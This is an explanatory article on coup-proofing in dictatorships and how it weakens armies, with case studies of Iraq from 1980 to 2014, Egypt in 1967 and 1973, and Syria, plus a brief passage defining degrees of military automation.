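# Coup-Proofing, Military Effectiveness and Automated Forces

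## What is coup-proofing, and how does it weaken an army?

Coup-proofing is political scientists' term for measures a ruler takes to make the armed forces less likely to attempt a coup, and less likely to succeed if they do. A ruler might put his cousins in command of the tank brigades nearest the capital, raise a guard that answers to the palace instead of the defence ministry, or forbid the army to hold large exercises. Such measures often protect rulers, but many also make the army worse at fighting wars, and much of the research on dictatorships at war concerns that side effect.

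A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Modern writers call this the guardianship dilemma, but the underlying problem is old. Machiavelli wrote that an able hired captain will pursue his own greatness, possibly at his employer's expense, and a poor one will lose the war. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) describes the two usual answers. A ruler can build an army strong enough to meet outside threats and risk a coup, or keep it weak and stay exposed to those threats. The paper then disputes the dilemma with its own formal model. The threat from outside the army can also be domestic. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) considers dictators who need soldiers to defeat mass movements but can be overthrown by those soldiers.

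Rulers have good reason to fear coups. McMahon and Slantchev cite a count in which coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Powell's *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (2017) uses a dataset with over 500 irregular exits from office. In it, coups removed more leaders than all other irregular routes combined, and more than five times as many as rebellions, the next most common route.

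A ruler may deliberately weaken the army that defends the country because that army can also overthrow him. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, distinguishes the state from the regime, meaning the particular people and institutions that govern the state at a given time. Foreign conquest usually threatens both, but a coup can imprison or kill the ruler while leaving the country's borders, ministries and tax offices intact. Powell, drawing on the political scientist Steven David, writes that balance-of-power theorists imagine a leader asking how a policy affects the power of the state, when the leader is more likely to ask how it affects his own chances of staying in power. A leader who judges policy this way may be satisfied with an army that loses a border province but never attempts a coup.

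### Coups, coup-proofing and military effectiveness

A coup is an attempt by a small group of armed or official insiders to illegally seize the leadership of the state. Talmadge counts only armed insiders, but this makes little difference because successful coups almost always need soldiers to take part or at least stand aside. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) starts from Edward Luttwak's 1969 handbook on staging coups, in which plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state apparatus and use it to cut the government off from the rest. They then need everyone else to accept them quickly. Assassins who kill a ruler without taking over his offices have not carried out a coup.

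Coup-proofing is a set of arrangements that keep any small group from using its part of the state to seize the whole. It need not make officers more loyal to the ruler. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, an article on coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that these measures help rulers stay in office longer but do not necessarily make officers less inclined in general to attempt a coup.

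Military effectiveness is how well a force turns its people and equipment into results in battle, from small-unit tactics to large operations. It is a different thing from victory. The Germans fought well and lost both world wars; the Soviet army fought badly against Finland in 1939–40 and won. Talmadge (2011), in *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, her doctoral thesis, breaks the idea into three tasks of rising difficulty:

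- **Cohesion under fire.** Units stand and fight when they meet the enemy, instead of deserting or surrendering.
- **Basic tactics.** Soldiers handle their weapons properly and use the ground for cover. Units can hold a fixed position, lay an ambush or carry out an attack that someone planned for them in advance.
- **Complex operations.** Different parts of the army, such as tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft, act together, and junior commanders adjust as the battle changes.

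She grades an army "excellent" if it manages all three, "adequate" if it manages the first two, "mediocre" if it only holds together, and "poor" if it breaks on contact with the enemy. The grades apply to conventional land war between states. Guerrilla war requires other skills, so an army with a high grade could still fail at it.

### Quinlivan's five measures

Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found five common elements of coup-proofing in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, whose rulers had stayed in power despite external threats, internal tensions and, in two cases, military defeat.

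1. **Special loyalties.** Rulers fill the posts from which a coup could start with relatives and with members of their own sect or ethnic group, and apply looser standards to the rest of the regime. Choosing commanders this way, for kinship, sect, party or personal ties instead of ability, is loyalty promotion.
2. **A parallel armed force.** Rulers keep a second force outside the regular army's command that could fight it. This is counterbalancing.
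3. **Several security agencies.** Their jurisdictions overlap, they watch the army and one another, and each has its own line to the leadership.
4. **Expertness.** The regime encourages technical skill among regular officers. Talmadge disputes this item.
5. **Money.** Somebody has to pay for the other four.

The third measure, having several security agencies, keeps the ruler from depending on just one, though it looks wasteful. In June 1973 the head of security in Iraq's ruling party, who had no rival agency to watch him, came close to seizing power. Quinlivan writes that having several agencies makes the ruler the single buyer in a market with many sellers of security, so the agencies have to compete in loyalty and diligence.

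The size of the trusted community limits the first measure. Suppose a ruler wants a division whose lower ranks, roughly 10,000 men aged 20 to 39, all come from one such community. In Iraq, men of that age made up 13.9 per cent of the population, so the community would need about 72,000 people (10,000 divided by 0.139) even if all of those men served. Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1 per cent of Iraqis. A ruler who faces serious foreign enemies therefore has to arm many people he has no special reason to trust, and most of the remaining measures are ways of coping with that problem.

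The money does not necessarily buy fighting power either. Powell points out that generous pay may keep soldiers from attempting a coup without making them much better at fighting, and that regimes often buy sophisticated weapons for prestige and then let them decay.

### Four areas of military practice

Quinlivan's list describes the structures around an army, while Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) examines four areas inside it: promotion, training, command and the handling of information. She argues that in each area, practices that help an army win battles also help officers overthrow a government. A modern attack and a coup both need several units to move quickly on a shared plan, under officers whom the troops will follow, without waiting for the ruler's permission.

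She describes two ideal types, an army built for conventional war and an army built to prevent coups. Few real armies match either perfectly. North Vietnam, Israel and the United States come close to the first. Her examples of the second include Iraq during much of Saddam Hussein's rule, Argentina under the military government of 1976–83 and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941.

**Promotion.** An army built for war promotes officers who have done well in battle or exercises and removes those who have done badly, with little regard for their politics or religion. Quinlivan and Talmadge both find that a ruler who fears a coup prefers loyal men. Talmadge adds that such rulers often select *against* proven ability. An officer who wins battles could also organise a conspiracy, and his troops and fellow officers might well join him. Removing such men deprives a plot of its natural leader, but it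 also leaves the army with worse planners. It can damage cohesion too, because soldiers suspect that their commanders are cronies who will waste their lives.

**Training.** Armies that expect to fight practise often and under realistic conditions, first in small units and then in large formations that combine different weapons. A ruler who fears a coup may see a large exercise as a rehearsal for one. It gives officers a pretext to move armed units, perhaps within reach of the capital, and teaches them to act together. Some rulers therefore ban live ammunition and limit how many units may train at once. The harm to the army depends on how strict the limits are. Talmadge's thesis predicts that if the ruler forbids only large exercises, the army can keep its basic tactics but will lose its ability to carry out complex operations. If he restricts small-unit training too, soldiers may never learn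 to handle their weapons properly.

**Command.** In the first kind of army, field commanders can make decisions without asking headquarters, and each soldier answers to one chain of command. Rulers who fear coups tend to centralise authority, so that even tactical moves need approval from the top, and to divide it, by running important units directly or setting up overlapping chains of command. An officer then has little chance of turning his unit against the government before anyone notices, and he can never be sure whose orders the neighbouring unit will obey. In battle, the same officer has to wait for approval while the situation changes, and he may then receive contradictory orders.

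Rulers also rotate commanders often so that they cannot build a personal following in a unit. Powell, citing the political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, counts this among the ways in which autocrats undermine their own armies. A plotter needs subordinates who trust him enough to risk their lives, and that trust takes time to build. A commander in battle needs much the same trust, and also needs to know which subordinates are competent. Rotation alone is weak evidence of a ruler's motives, though, because many armies move officers to broaden their experience. In an account of how Russian officers reach the top posts, CNA (2026), an American research organisation, reports that geographic rotation became ubiquitous among senior officers after a reform in 2010.

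**Information.** In an army built for war, units talk to their neighbours and report bad news upwards. But officers who meet to compare battlefield reports could also share grievances, so fearful rulers restrict contact between units, plant informers and punish people who bring unwelcome reports. These measures make it dangerous to sound out a possible fellow plotter. They also mean that a unit may not know that the one beside it has collapsed, and that headquarters, which makes all the decisions, bases them on flattering reports. This may be the most insidious of the four harms, because a ruler whose officers dare not report failure has trouble finding out how much the other three have weakened his army.

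### Rival armies

Counterbalancing affects all four areas at once. Ülgül and Demir, writing on Turkey, describe how leaders set up border guards, secret police or bodyguard units under separate chains of command, as an armed counterweight to the military. According to Quinlivan, this second force must be large, loyal and close enough to fight disloyal troops around the palace and the ministries, but it need not be able to win a civil war. It must also have real military equipment, so that regular officers take it into account. It protects the ruler largely by making a coup harder to plan. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) describe counterbalancing as raising the barriers to coordination among plotters. They must now win over the guard or plan to beat it, and each further unit they approach may contain someone who reveals the plot.

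The guard itself may be quite good. Its soldiers get better weapons and better pay, and they serve longer, so they have more time to train. Quinlivan finds the harm in the armed forces as a whole. Rulers concentrate scarce abilities, such as special forces, in the guard, where the rest of the army cannot count on them. They station regular divisions along the borders and leave the guard as the only reserve, the force that a commander holds back to exploit a success or stop a collapse. In Iraq and Syria, new equipment went to the guard first, so frontline troops began wars with older weapons. (Saudi Arabia did equip its frontline forces well.) The state also pays for many things twice, because both forces need tanks, guns and workshops. If the ruler keeps them from exercising together, as the logic of counterbalancing suggests he should, they will have to work together for the first time in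 battle. Iraq's chief of staff later reported that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

A third option is to leave coup prevention to the guard and let the regular army prepare for war, but Talmadge doubts that many frightened rulers would take it. She cites research by Erica De Bruin, who found that counterweights do not reduce the number of coup attempts but do make them less likely to succeed. Even a very good internal force might still lose to a competent professional army in a fight for the capital. Regimes with large parallel forces, such as the Soviet Union and Iran, usually took other precautions as well. Powell adds that a capable guard can help in a war only if the ruler dares to send it away from the capital, which rulers are least willing to do when they most fear a coup.

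### A counterattack in two hours

An imaginary case shows how these measures affect a single operation. At noon, an enemy column breaks through the front. An armoured brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers with tanks and infantry carriers, is waiting behind the line. It must hit the column from the side by two o'clock, before the enemy digs in. It needs artillery to suppress the enemy's anti-tank weapons while its tanks advance, and aircraft to delay the enemy's reinforcements. The two-hour limit is invented, but Talmadge's thesis lists counterattacks and the combined use of different arms among the complex operations that separate excellent armies from adequate ones.

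In an army built for war, the brigade commander hears about the breakthrough from the units next to it and uses his authority to move. He calls artillery and air force officers he has trained with, and gives his battalions a variant of a plan they have practised.

In a heavily coup-proofed army, an officer who has lost his position is afraid to admit it and reports that he is still holding it. A neighbouring unit can see the enemy tanks but is not allowed to contact the brigade directly, so its message has to go up to headquarters and back down. By the time the brigade commander learns what has happened, much of the two hours has passed.

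The commander now needs permission to counterattack. The ruler's staff have been watching for requests to move a whole brigade at short notice, and from the capital it may be hard to tell a counterattack from the start of a coup. Someone will want to check with the security agencies. The best artillery belongs to the guard, which has its own chain of command, so a request for its support has to go up to the ruler and then down through the guard. A request for aircraft follows a similar route.

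Suppose all the approvals arrive by half past one. The commander got his post because of his family. He joined the brigade two months ago, in the last rotation, and does not know which of his battalion commanders he can trust with the hardest part of the attack. His battalions have never practised advancing behind artillery fire. The guns must stop or shift just before the tanks arrive, late enough that the enemy's anti-tank crews have no time to recover but early enough to avoid hitting the brigade's own troops. When the enemy column turns north at ten to two, nobody in the brigade may change the plan without asking for approval again.

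Some of these problems are delays and some are missing abilities. A frightened ruler can remove many of the delays in a day by telling his commanders to use their judgement and talk to one another. He can even replace a commander in the middle of a battle. Training takes longer to repair, as Talmadge's thesis notes, and a new order can't make up for exercises the battalions never held.

These problems also multiply when an attack depends on several things going right in time. Suppose it needs five: the report, the permission, the guns, the aircraft and the battalions' own manoeuvre. If each has a 95 per cent chance, independently of the others, the attack succeeds about 77 per cent of the time. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it succeeds about 33 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but they suggest why moderate restrictions can ruin a counterattack and still leave an army able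 to defend a trench, which needs fewer things to go right together. The same multiplication protects the ruler, because plotters who need five units to move at dawn face the same odds.

### The dispute over expertise

Quinlivan and Talmadge disagree about whether rulers who fear coups want skilled officers. Quinlivan thinks they do, at least in a narrow technical sense. He argues that trained officers understand how much force an operation needs, so they will assume the worst about the palace guard and conclude that they need several times its strength. Recruiting more units adds conspirators and messages between them, which makes the security agencies more likely to hear of the plot. Trained officers will also want a detailed plan, which takes time and leaves traces, whereas an amateur might just drive to the radio station without one. As evidence, Quinlivan points out that Saudi Arabia,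 Iraq and Syria all built full systems of military education, from cadet academy to staff college.

Talmadge argues that skill makes an army more dangerous to its ruler, so rulers who fear coups limit that skill. She concludes that the trade-off between preparing for war and preventing coups is much more direct than earlier scholars thought.

Part of this may be a disagreement about what counts as expertise. A ruler can easily let an officer learn to plan at a staff college while forbidding brigades to practise moving together. Quinlivan himself mentions that fuel, and hence range, is commonly restricted on Saudi air force training flights. His argument also depends on the guard having enough tanks to deter an officer who counts them. Without a credible second force, skill would mostly make a coup easier.

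Quinlivan's and Talmadge's accounts are harder to reconcile on promotion. If demonstrated competence damages an officer's career, as Talmadge maintains, sending him to a good school first does not help much. McMahon and Slantchev argue instead that competence costs a ruler nothing while equipment costs a lot, so he does better to appoint able officers and give them less equipment. Whether competence hurts an officer's career affects how far down the army the damage reaches. On Quinlivan's account, a coup-proofed army can have decent battalions and still fail because nobody can combine them, while on Talmadge's the battalions may be bad too.

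### Why coups come before foreign enemies

Talmadge expects that a ruler who faces both a hostile neighbour and a restless officer corps will almost always give priority to guarding against the officers, even when the foreign danger is serious. This is mainly because a coup happens quickly, and whoever moves first may take everything. She calls coups "the ultimate offense-dominant weapon", using a term from the study of war for situations in which the attacker has a large advantage over the defender. Once a coup has started, it may be too late to respond, so the only reliable defence is to prevent it.

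Other threats usually give a ruler more time to correct his mistakes. Insurgencies last for years, often far from the capital. Protests usually take a while to become revolutions, and the government can negotiate, make concessions or use force in the meantime. Even conventional wars seldom begin with a surprise attack that captures the territory around the capital, so a regime that has misjudged its neighbour may have time to adapt. A ruler who has misjudged his generals probably will not have that time, so he needs his precautions in place always, including the peacetime years when the army would otherwise be learning to fight.

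This does not apply to every ruler. Nobody can observe a regime's fear of coups directly, so Talmadge uses two indicators that an outsider can check in advance: the strength of the regime's political institutions, and whether the country has a history of conflict between soldiers and government. The danger of a coup is greatest in personalist regimes, where one individual dominates both army and state and a rival can take power by arresting or killing that person, and in military dictatorships, whose leaders showed others how to seize power by doing it themselves. Established single-party states and stable democracies have much less to fear, so they are freer to build an army for war if they need one.

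A ruler's ranking of these threats can also change. Stalin moved towards practices better suited to war as Nazi Germany became the greatest threat to his rule. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes Iraq's improvement late in its war with Iran to a change in how Saddam Hussein perceived the threats he faced. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the fear of a coup and the fear of a foreign enemy conflict as neatly as scholars usually argue, because a general who seizes power in wartime inherits the war.

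### Degrees of automation

Armies can automate to different degrees. With AI decision support, software sorts reports, suggests targets or drafts plans, while soldiers and officers still decide and fight. In a remote-controlled force, human operators direct unmanned weapons from away from the battlefield, but they can still disobey or conspire. In an automated force, machines do most of the fighting and much of the tactical deciding that soldiers and officers do now. Quinlivan and Talmadge studied armies of people, so any conclusion about the loyalty or competence of an automated force is an inference from their work.

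## What happened to the armies of Iraq, Egypt, Syria and the Gulf states?

Iraq lost the Faw peninsula to Iran in February 1986 and took it back in April 1988. Egypt lost the Sinai desert to Israel in June 1967 and fought its way back across the Suez Canal in October 1973. Between its two battles, each government changed how it chose, trained and commanded its soldiers. These two pairs of battles are the most useful evidence from the region, because each army fought the same enemy on the same ground while its country's culture and form of government hardly changed. The comparisons for Syria and the Gulf states are rougher. Iraq is the best documented case, since recordings of many of Saddam Hussein's meetings survived his government.

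### Iraq before 1986

The Iraqi army carried out its first coup in 1936 and, by Talmadge's count, six more by 1941. It overthrew the monarchy in 1958. The Ba'th, an Arab nationalist party, took power in 1968 with the help of disaffected officers and removed those officers within two weeks. Saddam forced one of them at gunpoint to leave and become ambassador to Morocco. One of his generals later recalled that Saddam compared the army to "a pet tiger".

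Saddam's precautions followed from that history. The party's militia, the Popular Army, grew to 250,000 men by 1980, when the regular army had about 200,000. Party officials led it, and recruits got about two months' instruction, mostly with small arms. The Republican Guard, which an earlier president had founded to protect the palace, reported to Saddam alone. He gave senior posts to relatives from his home region of Tikrit. He bought modern Soviet weapons but let very few officers train abroad, because he feared they would come back as communists. In a recording from December 1980, a division commander tells him that a capable officer missed promotion to brigade commander only because he was not a party member. Saddam agreed to the promotion only after a long discussion with his generals, three months into the war with Iran.

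That war began on 22 September 1980, when Iraq invaded Iran almost without warning. In the south, five Iraqi divisions faced two Iranian divisions and two brigades, all understrength. Iraq had 2,750 tanks and Iran about 500 that worked. The Iraqis advanced slowly and did not seriously pursue the retreating Iranians. At Khorramshahr, a town of 70,000, about 3,000 Iranian soldiers and several thousand Revolutionary Guards held out with little more than rifles, grenades and petrol bombs. Iraq's tanks could not enter the streets without infantry, and its infantry had never trained for street fighting. The army had to put a special forces brigade and a Republican Guard brigade through an improvised course before they could take the town. The battle lasted about four weeks, and Iraq suffered about 8,000 casualties. Saddam then sent the Guard brigade back to Baghdad.

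By the middle of 1982, Iran had recovered most of its territory and invaded Iraq. Iraq held on with fixed defences, heavy artillery and, from 1983, chemical weapons. Its infantry became somewhat steadier, but by 1984 a Punishment Corps was operating behind the front to punish men who retreated. Such coercion can keep soldiers in a trench, but it does not help them work with tanks or aircraft. During fighting in the southern marshes in 1984, the Iranians built a 17-kilometre floating bridge, and Iraqi aircraft did nothing to stop them. According to a study that Talmadge cites, this happened because Saddam discouraged contact between the army and the air force so that they could not plan a coup together. Reports from the ground passed through several political offices before they reached a pilot.

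Iraq lost its outlet to the Persian Gulf at Faw in February 1986 because of these weaknesses. A division of the Popular Army guarded the peninsula, with about 1,000 reservists in the town. The Iranians crossed the river at night in a rainstorm, and most of the militia outside the town fled within two days. Some local commanders did not report their losses because they feared punishment, and leaders in Baghdad still believed the main attack would come elsewhere. Regular units and then the Republican Guard counterattacked for about four weeks, but their tanks and infantry failed to cooperate, and they did not dislodge the Iranians.

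Saddam tried to recover his prestige in May by ordering four divisions to seize Mehran, a lightly defended Iranian town. The general in charge wanted to occupy the heights around it. Saddam refused, apparently because this would have required elite troops he wanted near Baghdad. Iranian forces took the heights and attacked from them. The general asked for air support, but his request had to go through Baghdad, and approval arrived after his troops had retreated. Saddam recalled him and probably had him executed.

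Mehran is the clearest example in the Iraqi record of the trade-off between coup-proofing and military effectiveness, because each step has a documented political cause. The ruler withheld troops to protect himself and routed the request for aircraft through the capital to keep the armed services separate.

### How Saddam loosened his controls

After Faw and Mehran, Saddam's generals argued that static defence would never win the war. Talmadge traces the main decisions to meetings in July 1986 and March 1987. Saddam let the generals plan a series of offensives and rebuilt the Republican Guard to carry them out. The Guard grew from two brigades early in the war to more than two dozen by 1988.

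Saddam changed his practices in all four areas that Talmadge studies. An officer with a good battlefield record took over the Republican Guard, and Saddam purged incompetent commanders, including friends and relatives. He withdrew Guard units from the front and had them retrained from the squad upwards. The units practised attacks on full-size copies of Iranian positions, and some training grounds ran day and night. Many officers no longer wanted to serve in the Guard because the work was so hard. Saddam also ended the constant rotation of commanders, withdrew many of the political officers and allowed the army and the air force to talk to each other.

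Saddam still kept the Republican Guard, the regular army and the Popular Army under separate chains of command, although a few regular armoured and mechanised divisions also got extra training. He set up a new force, the Special Republican Guard, to protect him in Baghdad, and staffed it mainly with men from the old Republican Guard. This new force was part of the reason he could risk having a competent Republican Guard. He also tightened his hold on the civilian government and removed officials from outside his circle of relatives and old associates.

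The Guard's retraining had only recently begun when Iran attacked towards Basra, Iraq's second city, in January 1987, and the first results were modest. Some regular infantry units broke, and the Guard units that replaced them held. But when the Iraqis counterattacked, the infantry drifted south-west and the tanks south-east, and the artillery supported neither properly.

The Guard had another year to train before it attacked Faw on 17 April 1988. A naval infantry brigade landed on the southern coast behind the Iranian lines. Other Guard units attacked the southern end of those lines, while a regular corps pushed down the river bank from the north. The two forces met as planned, and local commanders no longer had to send their decisions through Baghdad. The table uses the figures in Talmadge's thesis.

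| | Faw, February–March 1986 | Faw, April 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Iran | Iraq |
| Iraqi force | One Popular Army division and about 1,000 reservists; regular and Guard units came later | About 100,000, mostly Republican Guard |
| Iranian force | Probably several divisions | Between 5,000 and 15,000 |
| Iraqi air support | Up to 200 flights a day, with little effect | More than 300 flights, better coordinated with ground units |
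| Iraqi losses | 8,000–10,000 casualties | About 1,000 |
| Result | Iraq lost the peninsula and failed to retake it | Iraq retook it in about 35 hours |

Four more offensives followed, near Basra on 25 May, at Mehran in mid-June, in the marshes on 25 June and at Dehloran on 12 July. In the last, Iraqi columns drove 40 kilometres into Iran and then withdrew. Iran accepted a ceasefire in August, on essentially the terms it had refused in 1982.

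### What else had changed by 1988

Iraq's army could look much better at Faw in 1988 than in 1986 without having improved at all. The Iranians outnumbered the Iraqi defenders by perhaps twenty to one when they landed in 1986, but by 1988 the Iraqis outnumbered the Iranian garrison by somewhere between seven and twenty to one. The Iraqis also used nerve gas against troops who had barely prepared for it.

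Talmadge replies that Iraq had been better armed than Iran for years without fighting well. It had nearly five tanks for every Iranian one in 1984 and about six in 1986, but its performance hardly changed. This rebuts the argument about national stocks of weapons, though national totals reveal little about the odds in a particular battle. The earlier Iraqi attacks are better evidence for her view. In 1980, Iraq had surprise and superior numbers and made poor use of both. At Mehran in 1986, four Iraqi divisions took an area held by about 5,000 Iranians, then lost it within weeks. Iraq's odds in 1988 also came partly from skill. It had to gather 100,000 men near Faw and convince Iran that the attack would come in the north, which its army of 1986 probably could not have done.

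Iran was also much weaker by then. It may have lost 50,000 dead in its attacks around Basra in the winter of 1986–87, and far fewer men volunteered afterwards. Its soldiers left behind unused ammunition, gas masks and more than 100 tanks near Basra in May 1988. Iran's leaders had also put revolutionary forces above the regular army and restricted training, so Iraq's reformed units were fighting an army with many of Iraq's old faults. The Israeli writer Chaim Herzog had called the war a "delicate balance of incompetence", and a modest improvement on one side could have tipped that balance.

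Foreign help is a less convincing explanation. According to MERIP's *Iraq Since 1986* (1990), neighbouring Arab states committed themselves more firmly to Baghdad after Faw because they feared Iraq would collapse. But Talmadge finds that most foreign military aid had arrived between 1981 and 1983, long before the army improved. The increase in conscription fits the timing better. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that Saddam conscripted about 30,000 men a year until 1985 and about 70,000 a year afterwards. He had kept the number low to avoid trouble at home, so the increase also came partly from relaxing a political control.

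Eight years of fighting probably helped Iraq's army because Saddam had begun to promote experienced officers and listen to them. IDA, an American defence research institute, argues that the length and cost of the war forced both sides to adapt, although professionalism remained rare. But Iran had fought for just as long, and its army was getting worse by 1988, so experience alone probably doesn't explain Iraq's improvement.

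Analysts also disagree about how much Iraq improved. An American military assessment written shortly before the 1991 war described Iraq's army as first-class. Kenneth Pollack, an American analyst whom Talmadge quotes, calls the gains modest. In his view, a better general staff wrote detailed scripts, which the troops rehearsed without learning to improvise. Talmadge accepts that the attacks followed plans closely but thinks the difference from 1986 was still remarkable. Part of the Guard's improvement came from taking outstanding officers from the rest of the army.

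Loosening controls probably made it possible for Iraq to carry out attacks of this kind, but the scale of its victories also depended on Iran's exhaustion and on poison gas.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

After the war with Iran, Saddam ousted much of the leadership that had won it. The purge was not complete, and the air force commander, for example, kept his post into the 1990s. Talmadge attributes both the earlier loosening of controls and their return to Saddam's view of the threats he faced. With Iran beaten, successful generals probably worried him more than foreign armies did.

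In January 1991, an American-led coalition began bombing the Iraqi forces that had occupied Kuwait. After more than five weeks of air attacks, its ground troops defeated them in about 100 hours. This defeat is consistent with the return of political controls having weakened the Iraqi army, but it is weak evidence, because the coalition's advantage in aircraft, sensors and training would almost certainly have let it beat the army of 1988 as well. The differences between Iraqi units are more informative. Some surrendered on contact, while others, notably in the Republican Guard, fought. They had the same ruler and the same enemy, though the regular conscripts at the front had also endured some of the worst bombing and shortages.

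Many observers expected the defeated army to overthrow Saddam, but Quinlivan notes that it did not. Some officers tried, and The Independent's *Saddam Hussein* lists at least six major attempts after the war. According to the newspaper, in June 1991 the commander of a brigade in the Republican Guard, which was supposed to stop coups, moved his troops towards the presidential palace while pilots bombed Saddam's home. Saddam was out, and up to 100 officers died in the reprisals.

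Saddam responded with more layers of control. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Republican Guard, Al-Haris Al-Jamhuri*, his son Qusay supervised the Guard, which shielded Baghdad from the regular army but had to stay outside the city. Saddam also added irregular forces, restricted the movement of units and limited social contact between senior officers. In 2003, an American-led invasion brought down his government in less than three weeks. RAND (2007) interviewed senior Iraqi officials and officers to find out why the regular army and the Guard had fought so little. Iraq had also been under sanctions for more than a decade and faced an enemy it had no hope of beating, so political controls can account for only part of the collapse.

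### Mosul in 2014

The United States dissolved Saddam's army in 2003 and built a new one. Nouri al-Maliki, prime minister of an elected government from 2006 to 2014, distrusted many of the new army's officers, some of whom had served the Ba'th. His office bypassed the defence ministry and gave orders directly to field commanders. He also appointed generals in an acting capacity, which avoided the parliamentary vote that the constitution requires for senior commanders. Critics accused him of choosing them for their loyalty to him and, often, because they were fellow Shia Muslims.

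In early June 2014, fighters of the Islamic State, a Sunni jihadist group, attacked Mosul, a largely Sunni city in the north. Estimates usually put the number of first attackers between 800 and 2,000. The army and police had more than 20,000 men there on paper, but far fewer were present. Some soldiers paid their officers a share of their wages to stay at home, and some units had left to fight elsewhere. On the night of 9 June, the most senior generals left the city. Their men heard about it and fled, and by the next day Mosul had fallen. Several divisions across northern Iraq then disintegrated, leaving large stocks of American equipment behind. Later that year, Maliki's successor announced that investigators had found 50,000 nonexistent soldiers on the payroll.

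Promoting officers for loyalty helps to explain why incompetent and corrupt commanders kept their posts and why their soldiers did not trust them, but it is only part of the explanation. American trainers had left in 2011, and much of Mosul's population resented the army as a sectarian occupier. Officers steal from payrolls even under rulers who do not fear coups. Nobody can say how the garrison would have fought at full strength and with honest commanders.

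One part of Maliki's system, the Counter-Terrorism Service, kept fighting through the summer of 2014 and led the recapture of Mosul in 2016–17. It too answered directly to the prime minister, and Iraqi politicians complained that he used it as a private army. But it selected recruits strictly, and American special forces had trained it. Answering directly to the ruler therefore does not necessarily make a unit ineffective. The Service differed from the divisions at Mosul mainly in how it chose and trained its soldiers.

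### Egypt in 1967 and 1973

Gamal Abdel Nasser and a group of fellow officers seized power in Egypt in 1952. To keep other officers from doing the same, Nasser put the army under his closest friend, Abdel Hakim Amer, and promoted him straight from major to major general. Amer kept the officers content with promotions, privileges and civilian jobs, and many became loyal to him personally. This protected Nasser from the army, but a ruler who relies on a trusted friend to manage the army may become unable to dismiss him. When Nasser tried to reduce Amer's powers in 1962, Amer resisted and kept control.

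On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within a few hours. Amer was flying to visit his commanders in Sinai at the time, and several of them had left their posts to meet him. Some Egyptian units defended their fortified positions stubbornly. But the next day Amer ordered the whole army in Sinai to withdraw behind the canal at once, without a plan for who would move first or who would cover the retreat. Israeli aircraft and tanks caught the columns on a few desert roads. Egypt lost roughly 10,000 men and, by Nasser's later estimate, about 80 per cent of its equipment.

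The air strike would have put any army in serious trouble, and part of Egypt's army was still fighting in Yemen. Amer's patronage had more to do with what happened afterwards. He was a political manager with little experience of large operations, and he personally turned a defeat into a rout. Senior officers owed their posts to him, so they were badly placed to contradict him.

Nasser dismissed Amer and arrested him that summer on suspicion of plotting to get his command back. Amer died in custody in September, officially by suicide. The new commander, Mohamed Fawzi, removed hundreds of officers, restored discipline and drafted many more educated men, who could learn to use complicated Soviet equipment. The army then spent about six years preparing for a single operation.

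The Suez Canal was up to 200 metres wide, and the Israeli sand rampart on the far bank was up to 20 metres high. Egyptian planners broke the crossing into small tasks and gave each unit one, such as assembling a particular section of bridge. Units practised on other waterways in Egypt, in some cases hundreds of times. An engineer suggested washing gaps in the rampart with high-pressure water pumps, which cut the work to a few hours. The infantry also practised with portable anti-tank missiles, because they would have to hold the far bank until their own tanks arrived.

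Egypt's attack across the Suez Canal began at two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973. By the next morning, about 90,000 men and 850 tanks had crossed. The planners had feared many thousands of casualties, but a few hundred men died on the first day. On 8 October, the Egyptians beat back a major Israeli counterattack.

Egypt's scripted operations ended there. On 14 October, Egypt sent its tanks east, beyond the range of the air defence missiles that had protected them, and lost about 250 in a day. The next night, Israeli troops crossed the canal through a gap between the two Egyptian armies. Egyptian headquarters mistook them for a small raiding party, partly because early reports played down their numbers, and sent forces against them piecemeal. When the fighting stopped, Israel had surrounded one of the two armies.

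Poor improvisation only partly explains this reversal. Anwar Sadat, who had succeeded Nasser in 1970, ordered the attack of 14 October to relieve pressure on his ally Syria, and his chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, opposed it. When Shazly later asked to bring armoured brigades back across the canal to deal with the Israelis, Sadat refused. These were political choices, and a ruler with no fear of his army might have made them too. The slow and optimistic reporting looks more like the old problem. Other things had also changed since 1967. Egypt now had the advantage of surprise and much better missiles, and Israel was fighting on two fronts at once.

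Egypt's army in 1973 and Iraq's in 1988 had improved in similar ways. Both governments promoted abler officers, allowed months or years of hard training and had their staffs plan every movement in advance. Neither army became very good at letting junior commanders change the plan. Rehearsal can make up for some missing initiative, as long as the enemy behaves as expected. It may also suit a ruler who fears a coup, because practising one canal crossing hundreds of times does not teach soldiers how to capture the capital.

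### Syria from 1973 to 2024

France left Syria an army of religious and ethnic minorities. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army*, Alawites, a religious community of perhaps a tenth of the population, served mainly as foot soldiers, and the army carried out three coups in 1949 alone. Hafez al-Assad, an Alawite air force officer, took power in a coup in 1970. The Bertelsmann Transformation Index, a German survey of governments, describes how he brought the army and a mostly Alawite security apparatus under his control. In 1984, while Hafez was ill, one of his favoured units moved into Damascus under his brother Rifaat, and Hafez had to persuade Rifaat to back down and then send him abroad.

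The Syrian army's performance in 1973 suggests that coup-proofing does not always ruin an army. *Assad's Army*, a Middle East Forum commentary by an Israeli veteran of the war, judges that the Syrian forces functioned well and nearly broke through on the Golan Heights. It attributes their defeat mainly to the quick arrival of Israeli reserves and to Israel's air force. This is one veteran's view, and Assad had been in power for only three years. Like the Egyptian crossing, the Syrian offensive was a prepared assault on known positions, which even a heavily controlled army can sometimes manage.

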